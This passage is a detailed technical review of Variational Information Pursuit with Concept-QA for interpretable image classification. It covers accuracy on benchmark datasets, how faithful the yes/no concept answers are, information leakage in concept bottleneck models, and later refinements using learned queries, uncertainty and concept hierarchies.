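For the 2024 system, in which Concept-QA supplies yes/no answers, Chattopadhyay and colleagues report the following accuracies, in percent:

| Dataset | Questions on list | Average asked | V-IP | V-IP with all answers | CLIP linear probe | Supervised ViT |
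|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 128 | 5.5 | 95.6 | 95.7 | 96.2 | 99.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 824 | 21.3 | 77.3 | 80.2 | 83.1 | 91.9 |
| CUB | 208 | 24.7 | 67.0 | 70.8 | 80.0 | 90.6 |
| Places365 | 2,207 | 32.1 | 46.5 | 51.5 | 55.1 | 58.2 |
| ImageNet | 4,523 | 49.6 | 68.2 | 73.8 | 80.2 | 84.2 |

The linear probe is a simple classifier that uses the same CLIP image vectors as Concept-QA, so it shows how well images can be classified from those vectors without asking questions. The supervised ViT is a network of the same design trained on labelled images.

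In the table, V-IP trails the linear probe by 13.0 points on CUB, 12.0 on ImageNet, 8.6 on Places365 and 5.8 on CIFAR-100. The gap is negligible only on CIFAR-10. These results don't support the paper's description of V-IP as close to these baselines on every dataset except CUB, where "an appreciable gap remains (about 20%)". The 20% figure matches the gap between the supervised ViT and V-IP with all 208 answers. That gap is 23.6 points at the point where the system stops asking questions.

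Of the 12 points lost on ImageNet, 6.4 come from replacing the image vector with yes/no answers and 5.6 from stopping after about 50 answers. On CUB, the replacement accounts for 9.2 of the 13 points lost, so better questions or better answers would help much more with birds than asking more questions. The 2022 version, which learned from human annotations, reached 76.7% on CUB after 14.7 questions, though it used a different question list.

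V-IP's accuracy is higher than Label-free CBM's published accuracy on both CIFAR datasets and Places365, and lower on CUB and ImageNet. The last two are again the datasets on which the CBM's backbone had been trained, so the new figures also do not settle which method is better.

V-IP was more accurate with Concept-QA's answers than with CLIP's for the same average number of questions on all five datasets, except at the low-accuracy end of CIFAR-10. The large question-answering model BLIP2 was practical only on the three smaller datasets. V-IP did better with Concept-QA than with BLIP2 on CIFAR-10 and far better on CUB. On CIFAR-100, Concept-QA did better when V-IP asked few questions, and BLIP2 did better when it asked many.

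### Are fifty answers a short explanation?

Ten perfectly chosen yes/no questions, answered correctly, could distinguish ImageNet's 1,000 classes, because $2^{10} = 1{,}024$. V-IP uses about five times that many. Its ratio to the ideal minimum is 1.7 on CIFAR-10, 3.2 on CUB and CIFAR-100, and 3.8 on Places365.

Some of the excess is unavoidable with lists like these. GPT wrote the concepts to describe particular classes, so many of them apply to only a few. A question with the answer "yes" for one class in a hundred provides 0.08 bits of information. Wrong answers add to the length, because later questions have to make up for them. The stopping rule probably contributes too, because on ImageNet and Places365 it requires ten questions in a row, instead of four, that hardly change the uncertainty.

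Fifty answers are few compared with the 4,523 available, and unlike a CBM's five or ten largest contributions, they are all of the evidence. A patient user could check all fifty against the photograph. But the method's goal, as Chattopadhyay and colleagues defined it in 2022, is a small average number of questions, and by that standard the explanations are short on CIFAR-10 and long on ImageNet.

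### Learning the questions

A better list of questions might improve accuracy and reduce the number that need to be asked. In the preprint, after 96 questions answered by CLIP, V-IP scored about seven points higher on CUB with 518 concepts from GPT-3 than with the 312 attributes written by people. In *Learning Interpretable Queries for Explainable Image Classification with Information Pursuit*, Kolek, Chattopadhyay and colleagues learned the list during training.

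They first collected about 300,000 phrases from language models. Each query on the list starts as CLIP's vector for one of these phrases. Training adjusts the vector to improve V-IP's predictions, and the system uses the nearest real phrase as the question. Changing a question disrupts the querier, which has learned to choose questions by their position on the list. They therefore alternate, updating the querier and predictor four times for each change to the list. With ten questions on CIFAR-10, this gave 95.12% accuracy, compared with 87.00% when everything was updated at once. Alternating brought no improvement on CIFAR-100.

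The learned lists gave higher accuracy than lists written by GPT on all six datasets tested, and narrowed the gap to a black-box network. Much of the remaining gap comes from restricting answers to yes or no, which this system does by applying a cut-off to CLIP scores. Using the raw scores instead raised accuracy from 74.52% to 81.65% on CUB and from 75.20% to 82.45% on CIFAR-100.

Kolek and colleagues also provide the fairest comparison with CBMs, because every method used the RN50 encoder. On CIFAR-10, V-IP reached 88.55%, Label-free CBM 86.77% and LaBo 87.52%. On CIFAR-100, the respective figures were 68.02%, 67.45% and 67.36%. V-IP's lead was less than two points on both datasets, down from a large lead in the preprint. V-IP also used raw scores here and was allowed up to 128 questions on CIFAR-10 and 823 on CIFAR-100, practically the whole list, so these results don't show how well it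 performs with short explanations.

The authors say that the gain in accuracy does not reduce interpretability, since every query is still a phrase in ordinary language. Some of the phrases make this hard to accept. During training, "wide mouth" turned into "feeding mouth" and then "freight maul". The system also identifies a jellyfish partly from a "yes" to "UFO", though that phrase does suit the animal's shape.

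In the same example, a class name appears in the explanation. The system asks whether the picture contains an "anemone", although "sea anemone" is one of the possible labels. CLIP wrongly answers "yes", which leaves jellyfish and sea anemone as the main candidates. The answer to the "UFO" question then leads the system to choose jellyfish.

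## Whether the answers are true of the image

Chattopadhyay and colleagues use "faithful" in two senses. In their abstract, the answers are a faithful explanation because the prediction depends on nothing else (*faithfulness to the computation*). In their experiments, an answering system is faithful if its answers match what the picture shows (*answer accuracy*).

V-IP's design guarantees that an explanation is faithful to the step from the answers to the label, but not to the step from the picture to the answers, so a complete explanation can still be false. When Concept-QA answers "yes" to "stripes", it does not show where the stripes are or what led to that answer.

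### One wrong answer about a shark

The authors' main worked example, a picture of a shark from ImageNet, contains such an error. Concept-QA correctly answers that the animal has scaly skin and is not a mammal. But when asked whether the animal lives near water, it answers "no". V-IP has no way to detect the error, and its next questions test whether the animal is a snake. After several more "no" answers, a question about marine animals gets a "yes". By the thirteenth question, only three species of shark remain.

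The system recovers because later answers can outweigh an early mistake. But the explanation becomes longer and contradicts itself, since it describes a marine animal that does not live near water. A reader can catch that contradiction, but would find it much harder to notice a single wrong answer that fits with the others.

At the end of the example, according to Chattopadhyay and colleagues, the system rules out the hammerhead after asking about a hard, spiny shell, a neck extending from the body, and small, beady eyes, which they call characteristics of hammerheads. But no shark has a shell, so the true answer to that question is "no" for all three species and doesn't help identify the one in the picture. Either the question was useless, or Concept-QA's answers about shells differ between species for some reason unrelated to shells. Chattopadhyay and colleagues make much the same objection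 to the version that uses raw CLIP scores, which chooses between two sharks by asking about a shaggy mane and a mahout (an elephant driver).

### The authors' test

To measure answer accuracy, the authors labelled pairs of images and concepts themselves. They took 1,000 test images from each dataset and had each answering system answer every question about them. They then drew 250 "yes" and 250 "no" answers at random from each system. The total is 2,500 pairs per dataset in the main text but 2,000 in the appendix, possibly because the appendix counts four systems and the results cover five.

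For each pair, one of the authors looked at the picture and answered yes or no. A batch of 500 took about 20 minutes, or 2.4 seconds per answer. That is enough time to check for "four legs" but little time to judge the markings of an unfamiliar bird. The authors do not report how often two of them agreed.

They report accuracy and the F1 score. F1 combines the share of a system's "yes" answers that are right with the share of true "yes" cases that it finds, and is high only when both are. Each cell below gives accuracy, then F1:

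| Dataset | Concept-QA | CLIP, cut off at its average score | BLIP2-OPT | BLIP2-FlanT5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.87 / 0.56 | 0.55 / 0.39 | 0.55 / 0.31 | 0.86 / 0.56 |
| Places365 | 0.83 / 0.45 | 0.58 / 0.42 | 0.76 / 0.18 | 0.87 / 0.62 |
| CUB | 0.80 / 0.54 | 0.56 / 0.48 | 0.53 / 0.35 | 0.70 / 0.40 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.80 / 0.62 | 0.58 / 0.47 | 0.73 / 0.13 | 0.83 / 0.59 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.80 / 0.38 | 0.51 / 0.21 | 0.86 / 0.07 | 0.87 / 0.41 |

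Concept-QA beats the CLIP cut-off on both measures on every dataset. It is clearly better than BLIP2-FlanT5 on birds, clearly worse on Places365 scenes, and close to it on the rest, although BLIP2-FlanT5 is far larger. As a comparison between systems, this is a good result for such a small network.

### Most true answers are "no"

The accuracies are much higher than the F1 scores because most concepts are absent from most pictures. The authors do not report how many of the true answers were "yes", but their results put limits on the number. The following figures are calculated from the published table, assuming that it scores all the systems on the same pairs.

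Let $t$ be the share of all pairs to which a system correctly answers "yes", and $e$ the share it gets wrong. Then

$$F_1 = \frac{2t}{2t+e}.$$

On CIFAR-100, BLIP2-OPT has an accuracy of 0.86 and an F1 of 0.07, so its error rate is $e = 0.14$ and its correct "yes" answers make up $t \approx 0.005$ of the pairs. Even if every error were a missed "yes", the true answer would be "yes" for only $0.005 + 0.14$, or about 15%, of the pairs. A program that always answered "no" would therefore have an accuracy of at least 85%, higher than Concept-QA's 80%.

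For Concept-QA on the same pairs, $e = 0.20$ and $t \approx 0.06$. If the right answer is "yes" for at most 15% of the pairs, Concept-QA wrongly answered "no" on at most 9% of them and wrongly answered "yes" on at least 11%. Allowing for rounding in the table, at most about 37% of its "yes" answers on CIFAR-100 were right. It still does better than guessing, because a program that always answered "yes" would get an F1 of at most 0.26.

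On ImageNet, the results for the CLIP cut-off imply that at least 14% of the true answers were "yes", so always answering "no" would be right at most 86% of the time. Concept-QA was right 87% of the time, but it missed more than a third of the concepts that were present, as it did with the shark and the water.

These percentages apply only to the test, because the authors drew equal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers from each system, regardless of how often each answer occurs when V-IP runs.

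Chattopadhyay and colleagues also scored the pseudo-labels used to train Concept-QA. On every dataset, the network's accuracy is within 0.01 of the labels' accuracy, and its F1 is within 0.03. It has learned about as much as it can from these labels, so improving it much would require better ones. Replacing GPT with Llama 2 lowered the labels' accuracy on CUB from 0.79 to 0.62. Chattopadhyay and colleagues call GPT's labels far superior on all five datasets, although Llama 2's had the higher F1 on Places365 and the higher accuracy on CIFAR-100.

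### A tiger in a scarf

Because its targets depend on the class, a well-trained Concept-QA has to infer the class in order to answer. This can cause *leakage*, meaning that an answer carries information about the label beyond what the concept's name says. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, defines leakage about the task as

$$I(\hat C;Y) > I(C;Y),$$

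where $C$ is the true answer, $\hat C$ is the model's version of it and $Y$ is the label. Chattopadhyay and colleagues do not discuss leakage. That it affects Concept-QA is an inference from how they train it.

The training target for "a garment" is 0 for every image of a tiger. If a network has learned this perfectly and is shown a tiger wearing a scarf, it will answer "no" when it recognizes the tiger with full confidence, even if the scarf is clearly visible.

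The false answer can even help the classifier. Suppose half the photographs from a circus show tigers and half show trainers, and a garment is visible on 90% of the trainers and 10% of the tigers. The true answer to the garment question gives 0.53 bits of information about the label. If the network answers correctly for trainers but says "no" for every tiger, its answer gives 0.76 bits. The false answers improve classification, so classification accuracy cannot reveal them.

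It also means that a truthful correction can do harm. The predictor learns from Concept-QA's answers, and in this example every "yes" to the garment question comes from a picture of a trainer. If a user changes the answer for the tiger picture from "no" to "yes", the correction will count as strong evidence that the picture shows a trainer.

One could test whether Concept-QA behaves this way by editing scarves into photographs of tigers and of people and comparing the answers. The authors did not try this, and their randomly chosen pairs would rarely include such a picture. The network may have learned the rule imperfectly, so an obvious scarf could still get a "yes".

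GPT's part of the target can only turn a "yes" into a "no", so it cannot have caused the false "yes" answers that made up most of Concept-QA's errors on CIFAR-100. These errors are more likely to come from CLIP.

### Evidence from CLIP and concept bottleneck models

Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models*, tested whether CLIP's score for a concept depends on the concept being visible. They chose a class and a part that usually goes with it, then compared pictures of the class that showed the part with pictures that did not. For birds, the average score was 15.58 with the part visible and 15.61 without it. Pictures of another class, which lacked the part altogether, averaged 12.73. The pictures without the part visible scored higher in half the comparisons on birds and 40% of those on ImageNet.

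This tests CLIP, not Concept-QA, but CLIP's score determines the target whenever GPT accepts a concept. Both parts of the target may therefore depend more on the class than on the picture's details. A tiger with its tail out of the frame would tend to get a "yes" for "tail", just as the tiger in the scarf gets a "no" for "a garment".

CLIP also tends to attribute a bird's main colour to other parts of its body, as Selvaraj, Guo and colleagues (2024) found in *Improving Concept Alignment in Vision-Language Concept Bottleneck Models*. A classifier using CLIP's scores for CUB's 312 attributes named the species correctly 76% of the time, but the scores agreed with the human labels only 24% of the time. Random guessing would do better than 24% on yes/no questions, so the figure probably depends heavily on how the researchers converted scores into answers. It should not be compared with Concept-QA's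 80%.

Other models can supply better labels than CLIP. Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, compared three models' labels with those of human annotators. On CUB, CLIP had a precision of 53% and a recall of 58%, while the object detector Grounding DINO reached 97% and 90%. On computer-generated pictures of simple shapes, no model's precision exceeded 32%. These models date from 2024 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

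The same study found that CBMs can predict labels well from poor concepts. Label-free CBM classified birds almost as well as a CBM trained on human labels (F1 of 0.68 against 0.69). Its concepts were far less accurate, with an average area under the ROC curve of 0.25 against 0.91. The 0.25 is puzzling, because random guessing would give 0.5. In a 2026 paper the group reports 0.45 for the same model, which is no better than guessing.

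Debole and colleagues also measured leakage by checking how well the concepts least related to the label could predict it. On a scale from 0 to 1, a CBM trained on yes/no labels from the model LLaVA scored 0.99 on photographs of celebrities but 0.02 on birds. A CBM trained on human labels scored 0.41 on the celebrities and 0.10 on the birds. So machine-made labels do not always cause leakage, and it can occur with human labels too. The numerical scores that these CBMs pass to the classifier can carry more hidden information than V-IP's yes/no answers, though fifty such answers can still carry a lot.

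Even meaningless concepts can support good predictions. In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) replaced learned concepts with random combinations of a network's internal values and still got competitive accuracy. They show that, under certain assumptions, a classifier can reconstruct the original values from enough random combinations. The proof requires scores that can be converted back exactly. Concept-QA's yes/no cut-off prevents this, so the proof does not apply to it directly.

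Their analysis of labelling errors is more relevant. Random mistakes in the training labels tend to cancel out, but the network learns the wrong concept from consistent ones. GPT's mistakes are consistent because it gives one answer for a whole class, so adding photographs of tigers in scarves would only add more examples wrongly labelled "no".

### Letting V-IP doubt an answer

Nahiduzzaman, Korevaar and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Information Pursuit for Interpretable and Reliable Medical Image Analysis*, test V-IP itself, though with other answering networks. They object that V-IP treats every answer as equally reliable. In their example, a system for predicting bowel cancer has learned that abnormal lymph nodes are informative, so it selects a question about them even when a patient's scan shows none. The answering network must still output "yes" or "no", and V-IP gives the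 answer full weight.

They propose two versions of V-IP to remedy this. One masks answers whose estimated uncertainty is too high. The other gives the querier the uncertainty of every possible answer, so that it can learn to choose questions with reliable answers. On five medical datasets, including skin photographs, X-rays and ultrasound, the second version was the most accurate interpretable method on four, and it used fewer questions.

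It makes the explanation less faithful to the computation. In ordinary V-IP, the earlier answers fully determine the next question. Here the choice also depends on the uncertainties, which come from the image, so a complete explanation would have to list them too. Neither version would necessarily help with the scarf, because a network trained to answer "no" for every tiger may give that answer with little uncertainty.

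### The case for some leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that researchers should control leakage instead of trying to eliminate it. Concept lists are usually incomplete, and a model restricted to an incomplete list cannot be accurate. He trained two CBMs on birds, each with only 22 concepts. The first used only these concepts and reached 47.6% accuracy. The second also had 500 values with no assigned meaning and reached 73.3%. Its concepts were almost as accurate as the first model's, and correcting them still improved its predictions.

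He calls leakage benign if the extra information fills gaps in the concept list and stays separate from the part of the model that a user corrects. He accepts that leakage can make corrections ineffective and may make a model more likely to rely on accidental patterns in the data.

By this definition, the leakage in the scarf example would not be benign. A yes/no answer has no separate part for the extra information, so correcting the answer also changes what the predictor infers about the class. His argument would better support giving V-IP another input that is openly labelled as unexplained. That might close some of the accuracy gap, but V-IP would lose its main advantage over other methods, which is that the answers are the whole explanation.

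### Adding a few human labels

Chattopadhyay and colleagues acknowledge that relying on GPT and CLIP inevitably reduces accuracy somewhat. To address this, they suggest labelling a small part of the data by hand and training on those labels together with the pseudo-labels. They also acknowledge that the method suits only image classification, because the pseudo-labels assume that the labelled object is the focus of the picture.

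Later work on CBMs suggests that this could help considerably. Selvaraj and colleagues added a few human labels per class to a CLIP-based CBM, which raised its concept accuracy on CUB from 24% to 64% and its class accuracy from 76% to 81%. In *Concepts Worth Having* (2026), Debole, Passerini and colleagues used human labels for 340 images, about 7% of CUB's training set. They fitted a Gaussian process for each concept. This is a statistical model that, here, tends to make similar predictions for images with similar CLIP vectors, and it also estimates how uncertain its predictions are.

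On CUB, this gave an average concept F1 of 0.82, against 0.48 for Label-free CBM and 0.86 for a CBM trained on all the human labels. The model's confidence also matched its accuracy much more closely than the other models' did. A simple linear classifier trained on the same few labels did about as well on two of the four datasets when the image vectors came from DINO, another vision model, so much of the benefit may come from the labels themselves. Concept-QA already uses CLIP's vectors, so the idea would be easy to try there.

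The time needed depends on the length of the question list. Answering all 208 CUB questions for 340 photographs takes about 71,000 answers, or 47 hours at the 2024 paper's pace. Answering ImageNet's 4,523 questions for the same number of photographs would take more than 1,000 hours, and the photographs would cover at most a third of its classes. The Gaussian process can reduce the work by picking out the concepts for which its predictions are most uncertain.

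### Checking concepts against a hierarchy

Vidal's group has since tried to make concepts more accurate by requiring them to fit together. *Hierarchical Concept Embedding & Pursuit for Interpretable Image Classification* (Nguyen, Ding and Vidal, 2026) arranges concepts in a tree, with paths such as animal, mammal, cat. The method represents CLIP's vector for an image as a sum of steps down the tree instead of asking questions. Each step is the difference between a concept's vector and its parent's. At every level, the method considers only the children of the concepts it has already chosen, and it keeps several candidate paths in case an early choice was wrong.

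Such a path could not describe a marine animal that does not live near water. On CIFAR-100, ImageNet and a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the method had higher concept precision and recall than the other interpretable methods tested, including a CBM. It also had the highest classification accuracy of these methods on ImageNet when trained on only a few images per class.

However, precision and recall here measure agreement with the path that leads to the image's class. Nobody labelled what was in each picture. If a cat is sitting on a car, "vehicle" counts as a mistake, and a scarf on a tiger does not count at all.
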